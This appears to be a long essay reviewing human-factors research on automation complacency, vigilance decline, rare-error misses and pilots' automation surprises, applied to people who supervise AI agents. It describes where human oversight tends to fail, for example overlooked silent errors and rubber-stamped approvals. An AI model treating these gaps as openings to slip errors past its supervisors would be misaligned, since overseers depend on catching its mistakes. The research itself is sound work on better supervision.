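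De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulator in which an automated motorway system steered and controlled speed. At one point the system failed, and drivers had to take over to avoid getting too close to the car ahead, but only half of them did. This suggests that people fail to step in outside the engine simulation too, but the study did not compare steady with erratic automation, and some drivers may have noticed the short gap and accepted it.

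Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) replicated the engine experiment and also recorded where people looked. With constant, highly reliable automation, detection was again poor, and people looked at the gauges less often. In related work, they found that explaining the automation's behaviour reduced the problem. If this holds up, supervisors who are told when a machine is likely to fail can get some of the benefit of an erratic machine without the failures.

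In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The share of failures they detected was mostly the same at each level, which fits the 1993 finding that the level of reliability matters less than one would think. Higher workload made detection worse. People also overlooked about 2.5 times as many of the automation's misses, where it stayed silent about a real problem, as of its false alarms. Every failure in the engine experiment was a miss, so its 33% detection rate may be lower than a supervisor would achieve with an agent that makes both kinds of error.

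A silent failure is especially hard to catch if the supervisor uses the automation to decide where to look. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used a simulated air traffic display that combined advanced automation with a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft. People were worse at detecting failures of the advanced system when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. A second automatic check helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first.

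### Missing a failure and checking too little

Moray and Inagaki (2000) thought that researchers had been too quick to call supervisors complacent. Nobody can look everywhere at once, so even a supervisor who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often people should check and then find that they check less often. Moray later proposed the word "eutactic" for people who check exactly as often as they should, and called those who check too often "sceptical". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be bad design.

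In the engine experiment, a fault that the automation missed stayed visible for 10 seconds. If one glance in that time is enough to catch it, someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds catches a third of the failures, and someone who glances every 12 seconds catches 83%. These figures are close to the two rates the researchers observed.

Whether participants checked the gauges sensibly depends on how much effort catching a failure was worth, which the 1993 experiment did not specify. Participants knew only that they should concentrate on the other tasks and also catch the failures. The 87.5% monitor failed twice in 600 seconds, so for someone looking every ten seconds, each glance had about a 1 in 30 chance of finding a failure. With the 56.25% monitor, the chance was about 1 in 9. If catching a failure is worth the effort of 20 glances, people with the better monitor should never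 look at the gauges, and could miss every failure without being complacent. If it is worth 50 glances, everyone should look every ten seconds, whichever monitor they have.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assign a penalty to each way a person could divide attention among the tasks, then calculate the best division. It was the same whatever the automation's reliability. (This also happens in the simple version above, as long as the penalty for a miss is large enough.) When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring than the others, so they did fall short of the standard. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as a supervisor gets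 used to a machine that nearly always works. Perhaps these people were slowly learning how to handle three tasks at once.

Defenders of the original finding can point out that the alternating group caught far more failures without doing worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have done the same without giving up much. This seems to me the strongest part of the reply, but scores on those tasks do not measure effort, and the alternating group may have caught more failures by working harder.

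Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, instead treats complacency as a pattern of attention that depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. On this view, calling people complacent describes their behaviour without accusing them of carelessness. The review also concludes that both experts and beginners show the pattern and that simple practice does not cure it, which would be surprising if the cause were a bad attitude.

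Moray and Inagaki were right that a catch rate of 33% does not by itself prove complacency. But an organisation that relies on a supervisor to catch failures still has a problem if two thirds get through, however sensibly the supervisor divides their attention. Telling a supervisor who already divides their attention optimally to be more careful won't help, so the organisation would have to give them less other work or make the failures easier to see.

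Accident investigators seldom have a standard for how much checking would have been enough, and after an accident any omitted check looks like a mistake. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, in 75% of cases. Aerossurance warns that this may have been a convenient label.

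### Whether an erratic agent is safer

In this experiment, a worse machine with a more alert supervisor did slightly better overall. By the rough count in the table above, the alternating monitor and its supervisors left about 8 of 160 faults uncorrected (5%), compared with 13 (8%) for the constant 87.5% monitor. This is not a good reason to make agents less steady, because the advantage disappears quickly as the steady monitor improves. At a constant reliability of about 92%, the two would be level even if supervisors still caught only a third of the failures. At 99%, the steady monitor would do better even with no supervisor.

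A supervisor's alertness matters more if the steady machine breaks down entirely. Parasuraman and colleagues worried about this case and suggested that complacency could do harm after such a breakdown even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable until then. They did not test automation that reliable. Even the better automated monitor in their study missed 12 faults an hour, far more than anyone would tolerate in an aircraft, and their participants had practised each task for only ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure comes closer to real conditions, although one failure in half an hour is still a lot.

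The result also concerns only one kind of unpredictability, a varying error rate. The engine monitor could only correct a fault or fail to correct it. It never did anything unexpected but correct, so these experiments don't show that surprises of that kind make people catch more errors.

### The 70% level

Although too much steadiness may dull the supervisor, automation that makes too many errors can be worthless. To find the point at which this happens, Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 data points from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses a situation, such as an alarm, and compared people who had this help with people who did the job unaided. Performance fell as reliability fell. The automation helped on average when its reliability was above about 70%, but below that level people would have done better without it.

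People do not reliably stop using the automation at that point. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and note that people may keep depending on a worse aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Dropping the aid would mean doing its work themselves, and in the studies that Wickens and Dixon reviewed, people tended to keep up their performance on their other task and do worse on the automated one, as the participants in the engine experiment also seem to have done.

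The 70% crossing point is an average with a lot of scatter around it, since reliability explained only 41% of the variation between the results. It must also depend on how well people do without help, since a 65% reliable aid may be worth having if they would manage only 50% alone. Where problems are rare, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well either an alarm or a supervisor performs.

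The mix of errors also matters. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an imperfect aid that warned of air traffic conflicts. The pilots did better when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it made the two errors equally often. But Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that when an aid was only 60% reliable and all its errors were false alarms, people did worse at their other task than people with no aid.

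How people respond to unreliable alarms also depends on whether they can check them before acting. In four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, Manzey and colleagues (2014) found that people ignored many alarms from a system that was usually wrong. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was genuine, even if looking it up took more effort, but went back to ignoring alarms when the researchers made their other task harder. Supervisors of AI agents can usually check by opening the file or running the program, so an agent that is right less than 70% of the time may still be useful to a supervisor who has time to check. A supervisor with five other agents waiting probably needs an agent that is right more often.

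## Long watches with little to do: from Mackworth's clock to drone supervision

Participants in the engine-monitoring experiments missed failures while busy with a joystick and fuel pumps. Other supervisors have too little to do, because the agent does nearly everything and almost nothing happens for hours. Britain's Royal Air Force had this problem during the Second World War, when its airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review about tank crews, recounts that the RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

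### Mackworth's clock

In his clock test, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white face one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. The watcher had to report each jump. There were 12 jumps every 20 or 30 minutes (accounts differ), so only about one movement in 100 or 150 was a signal.

In two-hour sessions, people's detection accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour and then fell more slowly. Later experiments with other tasks found the same pattern. Usually the full loss occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. The size of the loss varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two.

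Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching reflects results like these, but detection does not collapse at thirty minutes. Watchers miss a fair number of signals from the start, and when their detection rate then falls from 85% to 75%, misses rise by two thirds, from 15 in 100 to 25.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their performance jumped when it arrived. A second display, which told watchers when to expect more signals, made no difference. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption rather than the encouragement, because Mackworth found that urging people to be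 especially attentive had no effect.

### Drained or bored

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching for signals is demanding because deciding again and again whether something is a signal uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that these are particular resources for processing information, not a general store of willpower. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and they feel less engaged and more distressed afterwards, especially if the task was difficult. Psychologists had long regarded watching as undemanding, and thought people missed signals because monotony lowered their arousal or let their minds wander.

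The ratings show that watching is very different from resting, but they don't settle which theory is right, because someone who forces themselves to keep looking at a dull display is also working hard and not enjoying it. Grier (2003) calls the workload results consistent with a decline in resources rather than in arousal, which is about the strongest claim they support.

The theories lead to opposite predictions about an agent that becomes less predictable. If watching drains people, the decline should be steeper, because the supervisor has more to examine and can never safely look away. If boredom causes the decline, it should be shallower, because surprises give the supervisor something to think about.

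Experiments on timing mostly favour the first prediction. People detect signals faster and more accurately when they come at regular intervals. Scerbo and colleagues (1987) made the harmless events between signals irregular too, and performance fell, presumably because watchers could no longer rest between events. With the proportion of signals held constant, showing people more events per minute also makes the decline worse, even though a busier display should be less boring. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment also fits, since people noticed the failure less often late in the session only when they had other tasks to do.

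Some evidence also supports the boredom explanation. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the watchers missed signals throughout. But Jerison found that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues (1987) may have explained part of this conflict. In their experiments, extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance suffered and the decline returned. The effect of the telephone call is also hard to explain with the resource theory, because a message can't restore depleted resources, though it might persuade people to use what is left.

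The effect on a supervisor depends largely on how the agent is unpredictable. If it fails more often, the supervisor should catch a larger share of its failures, because people detect signals better when signals are common. If the failures come at irregular times, the supervisor should catch a smaller share. If the agent is often odd but right, the supervisor has more harmless events to examine, which would probably make detection decline faster during a watch. This last prediction is an extrapolation from event-rate experiments, in which the events were mostly flashes and tones.

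### Failing to see and failing to report

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be just as able to detect them, but want to be surer before reporting one. This stricter threshold reduces both correct detections and false alarms, so if both fall during a watch, it probably explains at least part of the drop in detections.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on long watches become less sensitive to signals or only stricter about reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to notice that a tone is slightly louder than usual. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity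 in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.73, suggesting that the loss was much more common than Parasuraman had thought.

Some of those losses may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Suppose a task is easy, with a true d′ of 4, and a watcher's catches fall from 80% to 60% only because the watcher adopts a stricter threshold. We would expect less than one false alarm among 200 harmless events both before and after the change. The researcher therefore sees fewer catches and no change in false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

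Thomson and colleagues (2016) tried to get round this by prompting more false alarms. Their participants looked for words that named four-legged animals, and one group also saw occasional names of other animals as lures. The researchers compared responses to targets and lures, and found that the threshold had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier literature, and consider it unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

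McCarley and Yamani (2021) added a third cause, lapses of attention, by looking at how detection depends on the strength of the signal. Someone who fails to report even an unmistakable signal was probably looking away or thinking about something else, since neither sensitivity nor threshold explains such a miss well. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, the evidence pointed to lapses instead. This somewhat favours the boredom theory, since a person whose mind wanders should miss some signals completely rather than judge every signal less accurately. It isn't decisive, because a drained person may also stop looking for a while.

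The stricter threshold may come from people learning how rare the signals are, and have little to do with fatigue or boredom. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then respond less often to match the real signal rate. This adjustment would explain part of the vigilance decrement.

### Errors too rare to find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a search task that resembled baggage screening, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

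People are also more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who regularly corrects an agent's date formats may therefore still be badly prepared for the first time the agent deletes a customer's records.

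Part of this effect is what a sensible person would do. In signal detection theory, the ideal supervisor stops an action when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a bad action than from a good one. The required ratio is:

ratio = (good actions ÷ bad actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For a supervisor with a fixed sensitivity of 2.5, the formula implies these catch rates:

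| Agent's errors | Caught if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Caught if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 actions | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 63% |

Even a perfectly rational supervisor misses a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Explaining to supervisors how serious a miss would be should help a great deal, provided they accept the extra false alarms.

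Real searchers also give up sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes misses of rare targets to both a stricter threshold and shorter searches. Other misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. People could catch these slips when researchers let them correct their last response. A delay of a few seconds before an approved action takes effect might let some supervisors do the same, but it would not help those who never looked at the action.

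Despite the prevalence effect, a supervisor misses fewer errors in total when the agent is more reliable. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, if an agent errs once in ten actions, its supervisor would miss about 16 of the 100 errors it makes in 1,000 actions. If it errs once in a hundred, the supervisor would miss about 3 of 10. The more reliable agent therefore does less damage unless its rare errors are several times as harmful.

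### Planted test errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant harmless ones to make them more common, as airport screening does. Frequent planting makes people more alert, so it is a poor way to measure their normal performance, but here the extra alertness is the purpose.

Recent laboratory work suggests that planting known targets reduces misses, but mainly for the kinds of target planted. People searched for a rare letter T among Ls. The researchers mixed in test trials that contained a known target and told people afterwards whether they had been right. This reduced the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In a second experiment, people looked for two rare letters, T and O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the test trials. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared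 in those trials, and carried over only a little to the other letter.

This is discouraging for AI agents, because they can make errors that nobody thought to plant. Planted file deletions might keep a supervisor alert to file deletions but do little to help them notice a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Planting errors is also laborious. Raising the error rate that a supervisor sees from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 takes about nine planted errors for every real one.

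Training might provide part of the benefit with less effort. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals did better in a later test, even when signals had become rare. Mackworth also found that the decline shrank when he told people how well they were doing. Supervisors of real agents seldom get this information, because no one can tell them about errors that went unnoticed.

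### Four hours with four drones

Mackworth's watchers had nothing to do but stare at the pointer. People on a long shift read, talk and look at their phones, and an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) allowed all of this. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The fullest account is Christin Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010). She is not the Hart who developed NASA-TLX.

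The researchers tested 39 people but, because of software failures, had complete data for only 30. Each person supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, in a room with two others running separate missions. An automatic planner assigned the vehicles to tasks. The supervisor chose areas to search, identified targets and approved strikes on hostile ones. There were only four targets, and one became findable each hour. The planner prompted the supervisor to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Everyone received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

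The mission required people to be busy less than 2% of the time, but they were busy for 11.4% on average because they created extra searches and asked for extra plans. That share was about the same however often the planner prompted them. Hart's analysis of the video recordings shows that they focused on the screen for 34% of the time, watched while doing something else for 22%, and ignored the mission for 44%. Focus declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. But Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally fell over the four hours, perhaps because people were still learning.

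The winner, a 19-year-old student, focused on the screen for 75% of the session and hardly spoke. The runner-up, whose score was almost as good, spent much of a two-hour stretch in a political debate with another participant, but he turned back to his screen about once every 85 seconds. His debating partner looked away whenever he did, but she looked at a project on her laptop instead of her mission, and she was not among the eight best performers. Two of those eight ignored the mission about 70% of the time.

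MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that people performed better with a little distraction. The experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted or attentive, and the most attentive person performed best. Across all participants, those who focused more tended to perform better, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and of borderline statistical significance. A safer conclusion is that some people can ignore a slow system for much of a shift and still do well if they keep coming back to it.

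Such glancing works when events stay visible until the supervisor looks. In this simulation the vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and a button blinked for each new plan. Someone who glances over every 85 seconds will see anything that stays on the screen for two minutes, but only about 12% of faults that disappear after ten seconds, as they did in the engine-monitoring experiments. An agent's silent mistake might remain in a file for weeks, but no alert would draw the supervisor's attention to it.

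Keeping busy also had a drawback. People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, because the automation tracked best without intervention. Each additional percentage point of time spent busy was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in the share of time that targets were tracked. A bored supervisor may therefore do harm by interfering with an agent that needs no help.

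The same laboratory then tried to bring people's attention back with alerts. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but may not have suited those who could stay focused without them.

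### Whether the watch creates the problem

Hancock (2013) argues in *In search of vigilance* that psychologists have partly manufactured the vigilance decrement. He calls it iatrogenic, the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. People who are forced to monitor a display increasingly stop doing so as time passes, and he would rather call this a growth in "invigilance" than a loss of capacity. Wohleber (2019) explains in *Vigilance and Automation* that Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and which workplaces need not copy.

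The drone experiment gives him some support, since people who could have sat idle made work for themselves. Performance also declined little or not at all on Adams's complicated displays, which suggests that the design of the job matters a great deal.

Wohleber contrasts this with the view of Warm and colleagues that better displays will not remove the problem, because automation moves people from controlling a system to monitoring it, which makes a decrement more likely. Wohleber also cites a drone simulation by Gunn and colleagues (2005) in which detection declined over time, so the effect is not limited to clocks and flashing lights. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, jumping spiders' correct detections fell from 57% to 40% over three periods of about four minutes, while those of humans fell from 80% to 70%. This is some evidence that modern workplaces are not the only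 cause, although the spiders' task was also set by an experimenter.

In *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, Hancock (2017) expects sustained attention to matter more as automation spreads. He disagrees with Warm and colleagues largely about what an employer can fix. If he is right, giving supervisors more control and more interesting work should prevent much of the decline, whereas if Warm and colleagues are right, supervisors will also need short watches and real breaks, however well the job is designed. Having something to do at every step does not seem to be enough, because people who approved a coding agent's commands one by one also caught fewer bad ones as the session went on.

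## Airline pilots and autopilots that do something unexpected

An airliner's autopilot seldom breaks down, but it sometimes does something its pilots did not expect. It may stay level when they are waiting for it to descend, or keep climbing past the altitude they have just set. Such surprises seem to be quite frequent and mostly harmless, according to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017). The pilots work out what the aircraft is doing and why, then fly on.

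Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots use cockpit computers, called these events automation surprises. Many of them involve modes, the settings that determine what the autopilot is trying to do. A modern autopilot typically has more than 20 modes. It can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft nears a chosen altitude, or act on something a pilot typed in much earlier. A pilot who is wrong about the current mode may give an instruction suited to a different one. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) includes a paper on such errors titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

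An autopilot can do something unexpected without malfunctioning. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published part of a report by a Boeing 757 captain about one such descent. The first officer had selected an altitude of 6,100 feet and a mode called "flight level change", which does not account for altitude limits along the way. While the captain was checking the flight computer's programming, the aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet just before a point that it had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher.

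### A descent that doesn't start

Here is how one mode change on a Boeing 747-400 leads to a surprise:

1. The aircraft is cruising in a mode called VNAV PTH, short for "vertical navigation path". In this mode it will start down by itself at the top of descent, a point that the flight computer has worked out.
2. Air traffic control changes the cruising altitude, and the pilot types the new one into the flight computer.
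3. The autopilot switches to VNAV ALT, a mode that holds an altitude. A short label on the pilot's main display changes accordingly.
4. The aircraft cruises on just as it would have in VNAV PTH.
5. It reaches the top of descent and stays level, because in VNAV ALT the pilot has to take an extra step before it will descend.

At 450 knots, an airliner covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. Pilots usually allow about three miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so each minute of delay in starting the descent leaves the aircraft about 2,500 feet too high. The pilot also has to work out why the aircraft didn't descend, and the cause is a routine entry made long before.

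Designers can look for such traps in advance. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby suggests describing the system's behaviour as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describing the operator's beliefs about the system in the same way. A program then searches for any sequence of events that makes the two descriptions diverge. If a pilot's mental model of the 747 lacked VNAV ALT, the search would find the missed descent.

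### Looking at the mode without taking it in

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) put pilots in this situation and recorded their eye movements. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a simulated 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour. A member of the research team played the second pilot and would not catch mistakes as a real colleague might.

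*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display and 25% looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5% looking at the mode labels, in glances that lasted 0.4 seconds on average. That is still more than 200 glances an hour, or roughly one every 16 seconds, so they did not simply forget the labels were there.

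On three occasions, the researchers displayed a label that made no sense at that point in the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot noticed that it was wrong, and only on one occasion.

The false labels may have been too harsh a test, because they did not affect how the aircraft flew. Pilots have a reason to pay more attention to altitude and speed than to labels, since altitude and speed show what the aircraft is doing. But they don't show what it will do next, and in the VNAV ALT test the wrong mode could keep the aircraft from descending. Four of the 20 pilots restored the right mode before the top of descent. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend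 were surprised and did not understand why.

These nine pilots may not have noticed which kind of VNAV the label showed, or may have read it correctly without knowing what it implied. The researchers tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight and concluded that gaps in it contributed to the problem. A record of what a supervisor looked at does not show what the supervisor understood, and neither does a log that someone opened an AI agent's proposed change before approving it.

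In a simulator study by Björklund and colleagues (2006), the autopilot changed mode 418 times over twelve flights, and pilots never looked at about 40% of the changes. They checked changes the autopilot made by itself about as often as those they had made themselves, although unrequested changes seem more likely to surprise them.

Altitude and speed readings do not always alert pilots to an unexpected autopilot mode in time. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had 12 airline pilots fly landing approaches in a mode that keeps the aircraft on a fixed slope. On one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which made the aircraft descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice until the aircraft was well off its proper path.

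Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, offer the explanation that skilled pilots decide where to look based on their current understanding of what the aircraft is doing, rather than scanning all the instruments evenly. They use that understanding to predict what should happen next and to choose which instrument to check for confirmation. This saves a great deal of attention when their understanding is right, but a wrong understanding leads them to look away from the evidence that would correct it.

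### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Researchers have presented pilots with the same emergency, with and without warning, to test how well they respond when the aircraft eventually does something they can't overlook.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) recounts that the study was prompted by several recent crashes in which pilots had failed to apply skills they had learned in training. When the emergencies came in the familiar way, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly. When they came unexpectedly, the responses were slower, less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unexpected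 emergencies had surprised the pilots.

Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. The researchers caused the stall with a strong tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator quietly adjusted the controls to push the nose up.

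The researchers told the pilots that one of the stalls would come when they crossed a landmark. The other began while the pilots were looking down to rate how sick they felt, believing they had moved on to an experiment about motion illusions. Half of the pilots had the unannounced stall first. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 for the announced stall and 8.4 for the unannounced one.

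All of them had practised the recovery shortly before. The researchers used the simulator's records to check four parts of the procedure:

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly, stall expected | Pilots who did it correctly, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and for long enough, to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
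| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In total, the pilots got 46 of 80 parts right when they expected the stall (58%) and 20 of 80 when they did not (25%). No pilot did better when surprised. The average time before the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

Some of this delay must come from the sickness scale, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments. But looking away cannot easily explain why ten fewer pilots began with the most important step when surprised. The pilots had practised only briefly and made many mistakes even with a warning, so thorough training might protect people better. Nobody came close to crashing, and the surprised pilots lost only about 185 feet more altitude on average.

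The pilots rated the surprise recovery as only slightly harder work, at 13.2 on a 20-point scale compared with 12.0 for the other recovery. A manager who relied on these ratings would have thought the two stalls nearly equivalent.

### Replacing one explanation with another

Landman and colleagues explain the result with the idea of a frame, a mental structure that links what a person knows about a kind of situation to what to do in it. A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame, which includes the recovery procedure. A pilot who is thinking about motion illusions has to notice that the instruments don't fit that frame, give it up and find one that does before the right procedure comes to mind. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

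This switching takes effort, and the pilot may remain confused or settle on another wrong explanation and act on it. In the missed descent, for example, a pilot might suspect a faulty autopilot or a mistyped route before thinking of the mode.

These pilots needed a new explanation, which may also be why surprise hurt them, whereas varying reliability helped people catch failures in the engine-monitoring experiments. People in those experiments already knew what a failure would look like, so they had nothing to work out once they looked at the gauges. A supervisor can therefore do better when an agent's failures come at unpredictable times, but do worse when they take an unexpected form.

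People working out a problem can also fail to notice other things. Sarter describes a French study of aborted landings in which one pilot concentrated for 22 seconds on reaching the right altitude and let the aircraft drift off course. The second pilot, busy with the wing flaps, did not notice either.

### Surprise and startle

Surprise and startle are different reactions that are easy to confuse. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Within about a tenth of a second, a person blinks and hunches the shoulders. If the threat continues, the heart speeds up and the body releases stress hormones. Surprise can occur without a sudden, intense event, for example when an aircraft quietly fails to descend. Thunder during a forecast storm can startle a pilot even though it is not much of a surprise.

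Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. In each of eight short flights, 26 pilots heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. On one flight, heavy cargo seemed to break loose with a loud scrape, and the nose pitched up. On others, lightning struck or the main display went black, and two flights were uneventful. The researchers expected both startle and surprise to slow the answers. Pilots answered more slowly when they were more startled, but the researchers found no significant link between surprise and response speed.

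This result counts against the idea that surprise itself uses up a lot of attention, though not decisively. Several of the events required no response, so the pilots could put off working out what had happened. They also heard the numbers through a headset, and may have been able to listen while working out what a display meant. The test measured how fast pilots answered an unrelated question, whereas Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots chose the right action. A surprised person might answer questions at normal speed while still misunderstanding what had happened.

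Stress can disrupt attention without narrowing it. When Vine and colleagues (2015) simulated an engine failure just after take-off, the pilots who found it more threatening looked around more erratically, were worse at ignoring irrelevant things and flew worse.

Software agents rarely startle their supervisors, because even a serious failure, such as a deleted database, usually appears as a line of text. Supervisors therefore mostly avoid the kind of reaction that slowed Chen's pilots, but they still have to find a new explanation when the agent's behaviour doesn't fit their current one.

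### Practising for the unexpected

Aviation authorities now recommend including surprise in training for recovery from a loss of control. An experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests that unpredictable practice can help a great deal. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft for about half an hour. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same failure several times in a row. The other ten faced a changing mix of failures and knew only, at the start of each pair of runs, that something would go wrong.

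Both groups then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. With so few pilots, the true difference in landing rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points, but even a 27-point improvement would be useful.

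The training did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The group with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilots with unpredictable practice had apparently gained a better understanding of how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unequally, which they could apply to a new case of the same problem. The test also came directly after practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

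Airlines have also tried teaching pilots a short routine for collecting themselves after a shock. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published an evaluation of one such course with forty pilots from the Dutch airline KLM. According to *Recovery from startle and surprise*, researchers had tested these routines only in simulators until a recent survey of pilots.

### From autopilots to AI agents

Airline pilots are selected, trained and regularly tested, and the 747 pilots flew no other type of aircraft. If most of them could miss the meaning of a mode label, office workers who learned to use an AI agent last month will probably do no better at spotting early signs that the agent has misunderstood a task.

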